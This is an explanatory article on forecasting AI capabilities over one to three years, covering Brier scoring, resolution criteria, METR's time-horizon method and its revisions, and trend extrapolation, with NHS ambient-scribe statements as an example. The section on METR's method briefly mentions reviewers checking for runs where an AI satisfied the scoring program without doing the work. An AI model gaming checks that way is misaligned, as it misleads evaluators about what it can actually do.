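# Short-range forecasts of AI capabilities and how to explain them to non-specialists

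## What a short-range forecast of AI ability is and how it is scored

A short-range forecast of AI ability is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do under stated conditions, from a few months to about three years ahead. Researchers and experienced forecasters predict test scores, the length of task a system can finish, and single events such as a medal in a mathematics contest, then score their predictions afterwards. Organisations also make forecasts, mostly unintentionally, because a public statement about what an AI system does is in effect a two-year forecast if it is left in place for two years.

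A hospital, for example, may have to tell patients what its AI will and will not do over the forecast period. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's web page for patients, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and your health care*, says AI may help to summarise clinical information, draft notes and letters, and put relevant information in front of a clinician. The trust promises that "Decisions about your care are never made by AI alone". NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* offers clinicians a similar sentence for appointments that use an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to the conversation and drafts the note: "The tool does not make any decisions about your care". Both statements may well be correct now, but neither has an end date, and a patient who reads one in 2028 will take it to be true then.

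### Able, reliable, used, allowed

A patient could take "AI does not make decisions about your care" in at least four ways. It could mean that the system cannot make such decisions, or that it makes too many mistakes when it does. It could also mean that the system would decide well enough, but the hospital has chosen not to use it that way or the rules forbid it. These are separate claims about ability, reliability, use and permission, and each can become false while the others stay true.

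An ambient scribe can do more than its leaflet implies. The language models inside these products are flexible, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks suppliers for guardrails to reduce the risk that users will instruct a scribe to suggest diagnoses. These guardrails would be unnecessary if scribes couldn't produce a diagnosis at all, so the scribes must already have some ability to do it, but we can't tell from this how good the diagnoses would be.

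That is a matter of reliability, which is how often a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to the same task. The same guidance warns that scribes may perform poorly with abbreviations, rapid speech and some accents, and may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. A scribe that handles one clear consultation perfectly can still fail with a different speaker.

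The NHS is expanding its use of AI without needing more capable systems, because use depends on money and management as much as on software. HTN, a health-technology news site, reports that NHS England has told providers to deploy the technology "at pace". According to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*, the £10 billion in technology funding is spread over three years, and an AI triage tool will expand to more than 200,000 patients after a trial at a Sussex general practice cut phone queues by 29%.

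According to NHS England, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in the instructions, labelling and promotional material. Two products built on the same model can therefore be classified differently.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separate technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They find that much apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from predicting different targets. An organisation that writes to patients needs the finer division, because the forecasts that researchers score are mostly about ability. Someone who reads one as a forecast of what the local clinic will do next year has skipped three further questions.

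### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast needs a date, a measure, a source and a rule for its resolution, that is, for settling what happened. "AI will transform diagnosis" can't be scored because no outcome would show it to be wrong. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the thing happened. Ordinary sentences fail this test more often than one would expect. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi company. "Expand" might mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those happen months apart.

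Whether a short-range forecast is scored as correct depends heavily on its date. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the following twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, it grades them publicly without editing the wording. The 2023 report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The 2024 report marked this a miss, and the prediction came true only after the deadline. An error in timing like this matters to anyone who has to sign a contract based on the forecast.

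Forecasters of AI usually measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a three-year forecast may come due after its benchmark has stopped being useful for comparing the top systems.

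The choice of source and rule can change how a question resolves. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Something similar seems to have happened with AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts. A betting market on whether any AI would win gold by the end of that year used the websites of two prize competitions as its source. In the trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a copy of the market's page, "Yes"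 sold for a tenth of a cent, which suggests that traders expected the market to resolve "no" despite the announcements.

Metaculus therefore advises question writers to define every term, consider edge cases and name a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Even careful writers fail fairly often. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled.

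For the hospital, the question might be, "By 31 December 2028, will the UK medical devices regulator have registered at least one ambient scribe whose declared purpose includes suggesting diagnoses?" The fall-back source might be the manufacturers' own instructions for use. This question covers only permission. Forecasting ability would need a second question, perhaps about the best score on a named set of recorded consultations. Forecasting reliability would need a third, with each recording run many times.

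### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, the forecaster deserves a mark. The usual one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring scheme that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to say something other than what they believed. For one yes/no question, the modern form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

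where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.)

The Olympiad supplies a worked example. In a 2022 tournament, one group of forecasters gave 2.3% to the gold-level result that came in July 2025 and another gave 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The event happened, so o is 1:

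- 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.977², or about 0.95.
- 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)² = 0.914², or about 0.84.
- 50% would have scored (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

If no AI had reached gold level, the same three forecasts would have scored about 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.25. Confidence hurts a forecast's score much more when the forecast is wrong than it helps when the forecast is right.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give a short proof in *Foresight Arena*. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster says p, the average score to expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term comes from the randomness of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The first term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, or 0.30 by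 rounding up to certainty.

An average Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish occasions when an event happens from occasions when it doesn't. Forecasts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found them poorly calibrated. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. But even perfectly calibrated forecasts can fail to distinguish one occasion from another. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

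A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the research project that made the term known, superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in the first year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that their accuracy stayed high across hundreds of questions, two years in a row, which suggests that they had not merely been lucky. The questions were geopolitical, however, so their skill may not carry over to forecasting AI.

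### Why one question proves little

The Olympiad question alone can't show whether the forecasters misjudged AI or an unlikely event happened by chance. A score of 0.95 is far worse than the 0.081 that superforecasters averaged on the question set in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, but an event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to 43 such events would expect one of them to occur. They would score 0.95 on that one and almost 0 on each of the other 42, for an excellent average of about 0.02. The result does favour the 8.6% forecast over the 2.3% one by a factor of nearly four (8.6 divided by 2.3), which is some evidence, but not much.

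Bosse and colleagues point out that a forecast is a probability, but each question resolves only once, as yes or no. It therefore takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study by a member of Metaculus' staff, compares a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with one who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Even over 50 questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score about 24% of the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 Brier points over a prediction market, and roughly four times as many for an advantage of 0.01.

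Both calculations make a test look more informative than it is, because they treat the questions as independent, and questions about AI seldom are. One unexpectedly strong model can settle several benchmark questions at once, so a forecaster who got four of them wrong in the same year may have made a single mistake.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the gold medals gave little information about progress in ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any that AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or surprised everyone.

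### Two simple rivals

A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain each time, which was how often it rained in that sample, would have scored 0.42. The gap between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill. Forecasts of AI ability can be compared with two obvious baselines of this kind, neither of which requires any expertise.

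A no-change baseline predicts that the next value will equal the present one, while a trend baseline predicts that the next step will be like the last. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 45% a year ago and is 60% today. For a year from now, the no-change baseline gives 60% and a straight-line trend gives 75%. For three years from now, the trend gives 105%, which is impossible, so even a mechanical baseline requires some judgement about when scores will level off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the score at the time of the forecast beside the median forecast and the result, which makes it easy to compare the forecast with the no-change baseline. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the starting score was 0.60, so the no-change prediction was also 0.60.

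These baselines are harder to beat than they look. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither of them across the questions resolved so far, which covered much more than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The State of AI Report team writes that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". On AI benchmarks, where scores have risen fast, the no-change baseline is usually the easier one to beat, so a forecaster who beats only that one has shown little skill.

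Even so, most organisations publish a no-change forecast. A hospital that writes "AI does not do this" on an undated page, meaning that AI cannot do it, is predicting that AI ability will not change, and it repeats that prediction every day the page stays up.

### Why one to three years

The period matters because organisations make commitments that cover it. HTN reports that NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* covers 2026/27 to 2028/29 and that providers must submit three-year revenue and workforce plans. A workforce plan contains assumptions, written or unwritten, about which tasks will still need staff in its third year. Similarly, a course designed this year teaches people who will be working with the systems of the year after next. Promises to patients last about as long. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Ambient Voice Technology 'AI-Scribe' FAQs*, which assure families that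 the clinician "always has final oversight", are part of an AI strategy for 2025 to 2028. On 31 March 2026, NHS England stopped updating the website that carries its model sentence for clinicians.

Much shorter forecasts come too late to change a contract, and much longer ones resolve too late for anyone to learn from them. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 had known outcomes when the organisers reviewed its accuracy, and the next batch resolves in 2030. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Shorter questions can supply them. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), who study how to identify skilled forecasters, advise tournament designers who have enough resources to begin with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. Questions that short can produce a track record before a three-year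 plan ends.

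## How AI ability is measured in units that can be forecast

A forecasting question about AI that resolves in a year or two needs a measure that can still change in that time. Percentage scores on benchmarks often can't, because they stop at 100%, and in practice a little lower, since some tasks are broken or have wrong answers in the key. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a system that solves all the others scores 98%, and so does every stronger system after it. The benchmark is then saturated, and readers would learn little from a correct forecast of 98% for 2028 about how much the systems had improved.

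A percentage point also means different things at different levels. Improving from 50% to 51% reduces failures from 50 tasks in a hundred to 49, which few users would notice, while improving from 98% to 99% halves them. The mix of tasks also affects how steadily scores rise. If a benchmark has sixty school-level questions, forty research-level ones and nothing in between, a steadily improving AI will climb to 60%, stay there for months until it can answer research-level questions, and then start climbing again. Forecasters who extend the early climb will miss the pause, and those who extend the flat months will predict no further progress.

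### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, a unit with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this unit to express AI ability in terms of human ability. The main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds in half of attempts.

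The researchers first collect tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the answer is right. Each also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Finding a fault in a complex system can count as a long task when each repair exposes the next problem.

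METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for two times means multiplying them and taking the square root. Successes at one hour and four hours therefore give a task length of two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, or 25% more. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that the choice of average makes about that much difference across the whole set of tasks.

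Next, the AI attempts each of the same tasks six times. METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Only success or failure counts, not the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. A ten-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works alone for ten hours, a misreading that METR corrects in the first answer of its FAQ.

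### The curve and a worked example

The last two steps are statistical. METR fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to the length of the task, and then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so that going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half.

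Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and b is 0.6. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8:

- Rearranging the formula gives b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.
- Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than 10 hours.
- Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 10/5, or 2 hours.

The same AI would complete about 88% of one-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. A manager who heard "ten hours" and gave the AI a day-long task would see it fail nearly half the time.

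The steepness matters as much as the horizon for anyone who needs reliable work. The same 10-hour AI has an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours if b is 0.9, but less than an hour if b is 0.4. A METR author warns that the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If an AI starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the estimated 80% horizon even though the AI got no worse at short tasks.

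The formula would also give this AI a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but METR doesn't publish such figures. By one estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no AI could reach 99% at any length, so every AI would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Some work, such as in a hospital or a bank, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and the method can't measure horizons at those rates.

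The curve also quantifies the problem with percentages. If the AI's horizon doubles while b stays at 0.6, its success rate rises from 50% to 65% on some tasks, from 95% to 97% on easier ones, and from 5% to 9% on harder ones. The same improvement adds fifteen, two or four percentage points, depending on which tasks the benchmark contains, but in time-horizon units it is always one doubling.

A 50% horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern throughout the data. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were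 an independent draw from the fitted curve. So running a failed task again often won't help, and task length alone is a poor guide to which tasks will fail.

### From 2025 to January 2026

The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, which made only a small difference.

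New tasks changed the estimates for AI systems that had not themselves changed. GPT-5's horizon went up by 55%, and one version of GPT-4 lost 57%. With the older models lower and the newer ones higher, the recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
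| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and reused its earlier estimates for them. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the new set is better overall. A doubling time depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, so a question about the time horizon in 2028 should specify the set, or what happens if METR replaces it.

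### When the time horizon saturates

Task length has no upper limit, but every set of test tasks has a longest task. When an AI completes nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve barely falls to 50% within their range, and the point where it crosses 50% depends on a few of the longest tasks. METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling the tasks many times and refitting the curve each time. If the estimate depends on only a few tasks, it varies widely between samples, which makes the confidence interval wide.

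Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or between three and four doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is nearly sixteen months of progress, so the measurement could hardly distinguish this model from one released a year later.

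Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original task set and 2.3 times with the larger one. But long tasks are expensive, because someone has to be paid to spend days on each. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

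### The November 2026 update

METR published a new measurement with harder tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

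Some press accounts gave longer task lengths. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At eight hours a day, 27 hours is closer to three and a half days.

AI progress has clearly been much faster recently than it was from 2019 to 2025, but it is harder to tell whether it sped up or slowed down during 2026. The doubling-time estimates of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months do not establish continued acceleration, because in January Time Horizon 1.1 had already given 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models from 2024 onwards, which is shorter than the November figure of 3.6 months. The tasks have also changed since January, and the previous change of tasks was enough to move a doubling time by a fifth.

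The update also includes tasks that need judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Since none of the designs was considered useful, the bar is presumably lower than the standard for work METR would adopt.

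Grades like these show whether performance rose or fell over a year but not by how much, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Faisal also notes that there are few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For now, a forecaster who wants a number has to forecast performance on the checkable tasks and then decide how far the result applies to the others.

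The two kinds of task probably differ because of how AI companies train their models, which affects every measurement of this sort. Companies rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer. METR also needs tasks that a program can check, so that it can score thousands of runs, and METR's author acknowledges that companies can train on any such task. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its finding that progress has accelerated on three measures. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and other work may not have sped up as much. Time horizons are therefore likely to overstate AI's ability at work that no program can grade, including much of what companies do.

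### Uncertain human times

METR has timed people on most of its shorter tasks but on few of the long ones, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Experts estimated the lengths of 29% of all 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates.

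The measured times also depend on choices. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if a person gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with these uncertainties included. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

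If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the measured growth would be too slow.

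The people also started each task with no prior knowledge of the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so a 27-hour horizon covers less than 27 hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Large differences between domains

A model's time horizon for software can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, according to METR's author. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at processing images. METR's author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes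 for making coffee in the real world, while its horizon for software was around two hours.

The unit doesn't work in some fields because it requires tasks that take people longer to be harder for AI as well. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this relation is weak for understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found that the price of jobs in a set of freelance software work, which should reflect the hours they need, had no correlation with whether a model could do them. If length doesn't predict difficulty, the success curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

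METR's figures are of limited use to a hospital because no one has established that the length of a consultation predicts how well an ambient scribe will summarise it. A short appointment with two people talking at once could easily be harder to summarise than a long one with a single clear speaker.

### A flat stretch in the scale

Even for software, the formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in METR's curve with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), which can rise or stay level but never fall. The function is the same for every AI, and the data determine its shape. A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two half-hour tasks needn't be equally hard.

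The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range and nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

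To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, including three versions of the Brier score. Both their models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve. Most of the gain came from a few AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose estimates changed so much that some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs.

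The re-analysis doesn't dispute the exponential growth, and it changes the trend little. It estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published series. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability, with slightly wrong labels in the middle of its time scale.

The tasks in the re-analysis end at about 30 hours, which is a problem for forecasts because there is no particular reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. If difficulty rises only slowly with length beyond that point, measured horizons could jump from 30 hours to 300 with only a modest improvement in AI. They could also stall while AI goes on improving as before, if difficulty rises steeply.

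### Epoch's composite index

Epoch AI's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. It uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods also used for standardised school tests, to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Suppose researchers have run models A and B on an old benchmark, and models B and C on a newer and harder one. B's two results link the benchmarks, so researchers can put A and C on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it without breaking the series, which makes the index attractive for forecasts of several years. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the number is harder to interpret than a length of time. A board can picture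 a task that takes a week, but an extra ten points on the index doesn't correspond to anything so concrete. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and all six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

### Whether any scale of ability is even

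Some critics doubt that any measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Diamond is 10 and corundum 9, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether diamond is slightly harder or several times harder. Similarly, benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but perhaps not how much better. If so, the question "how fast is AI improving?" has no definite answer.

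Equal improvements in a score can also differ in value. A system that made a major scientific discovery on one attempt in a hundred would already be extraordinary, and doubling its success rate would matter less than reaching that first 1%. For a driverless car, the last fraction of a per cent of reliability determines whether anyone can use it. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the unit. Time horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours, which is the same as growing linearly when measured in doublings.

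METR's author concedes much of this, agreeing that individual horizons are imprecise and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another, but defends the slope of the long trend, which covers such a wide range that quite large errors hardly affect it. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of perhaps half a second or three seconds. Reaching 27 hours by November 2026 takes about 17.6 doublings from half a second, or one every 5.3 months, and 15 doublings from three seconds, or one every 6.2 months. A sixfold difference in the starting point therefore changes the average doubling time by less than a month.

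This answers the complaint about noise well. It doesn't show that equal increases in the unit represent equal increases in ability, but a short-range forecast doesn't require that. The question "By the end of 2028, will a public model reach 200 hours on METR's tasks?" is about the length of tasks, which people care about for its own sake, and it can be resolved whether or not 200 hours represents twice the ability of 100.

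The defence is weaker for forecasts of one to three years, because these depend mostly on the recent slope. A rise in the time horizon from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is less than five doublings in 20 months, or about one every 4.2 months. If the estimated human times for only the longest tasks are too high by a factor of 2.3, the 27 hours become about 12, and the doubling time lengthens to 5.6 months. Over the next two years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 50 at the first rate and about 20 at the second.

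## Forecasting by extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI ability is to assume that it will keep improving at its recent rate. A forecaster picks a measure, plots its past values against the release dates of the AI systems, fits a line and reads off the value for a future date. If the measure grows by doubling, as the time horizon does, the forecaster plots its logarithm, because steady doubling then appears as a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, and the forecast is

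h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's original tasks. For the end of 2026, thirteen months later, the formula gives very different answers at two plausible doubling times:

- At 7 months, there are 13/7 = 1.86 doublings. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, to about 17 hours.
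- At 3.6 months, there are 13/3.6 = 3.61 doublings. The horizon grows by a factor of 12.2, to about 59 hours.

In eight-hour days, that is a task of about two days or one of about a week and a half.

The forecast range has to widen further into the future, mainly because the doubling time, d, is uncertain. If the starting value is 30% too low, every later forecast is also 30% too low, but an error in the doubling time compounds. Forecasts that assume doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months differ by a factor of 1.8 after six months, 3.4 after thirteen months, 9 after two years and 29 after three.

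A percentage score needs a different curve because it can't pass 100%. The usual choice is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off towards a ceiling:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(at + b)))

Here a sets how fast the score rises and b sets when it rises. The earlier benchmark rose from 45% to 60% in a year, and a straight line through those two points soon passed 100%. An S-curve through the same points gives 73% after one more year, 83% after two and 90% after three.

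METR doesn't fit an S-curve to time horizons because it has seen no evidence that their growth is slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a forecaster who has only that part can't locate the ceiling. Small differences in the data would greatly change the estimate of where it is.

### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on which past models the forecaster includes, as METR's January 2026 figures showed. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon by thirteen months at each of those rates gives these forecasts for the end of 2026:

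| Models included | Original tasks, from 4.8 hours | Time Horizon 1.1, from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 25 hours | 43 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 60 hours | 120 hours |

(METR rounds its long-run doubling time of 196 days to seven months, but it is nearer six and a half, which is why the table begins at 20 hours and not 17.)

The largest forecast is six times the smallest, although they all start from the same model and use the same formula. Statistical error adds to the spread. For models from 2023 onwards, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time on the newer tasks runs from 107 to 161 days. That interval alone gives forecasts from 29 to 69 hours.

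Fitting a trend over a long period averages out more noise, but it gives weight to models from 2019 that companies built very differently from today's. A trend fitted over a short period relies on few models, so its slope can change quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. Five months later, METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together, on its original tasks, was 109 days, shorter than either. The strong models of late 2025 probably explain much of the change.

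Statistics alone can't settle which period to use. Someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 for a temporary reason should use the long trend, and someone who thinks the cause will last should use the recent one.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a little higher because the recent trend might be faster.

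Cotra had reason to be wary of the faster trend, having overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark in a forecasting survey a year earlier. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after the forecast.

METR's staff had expected something similar. In an informal poll, taken when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. Ten gave an average probability of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median forecast a little above 20 hours. The staff also saw only about a 60% chance that the question could be settled clearly, because METR had few tasks longer than eight hours.

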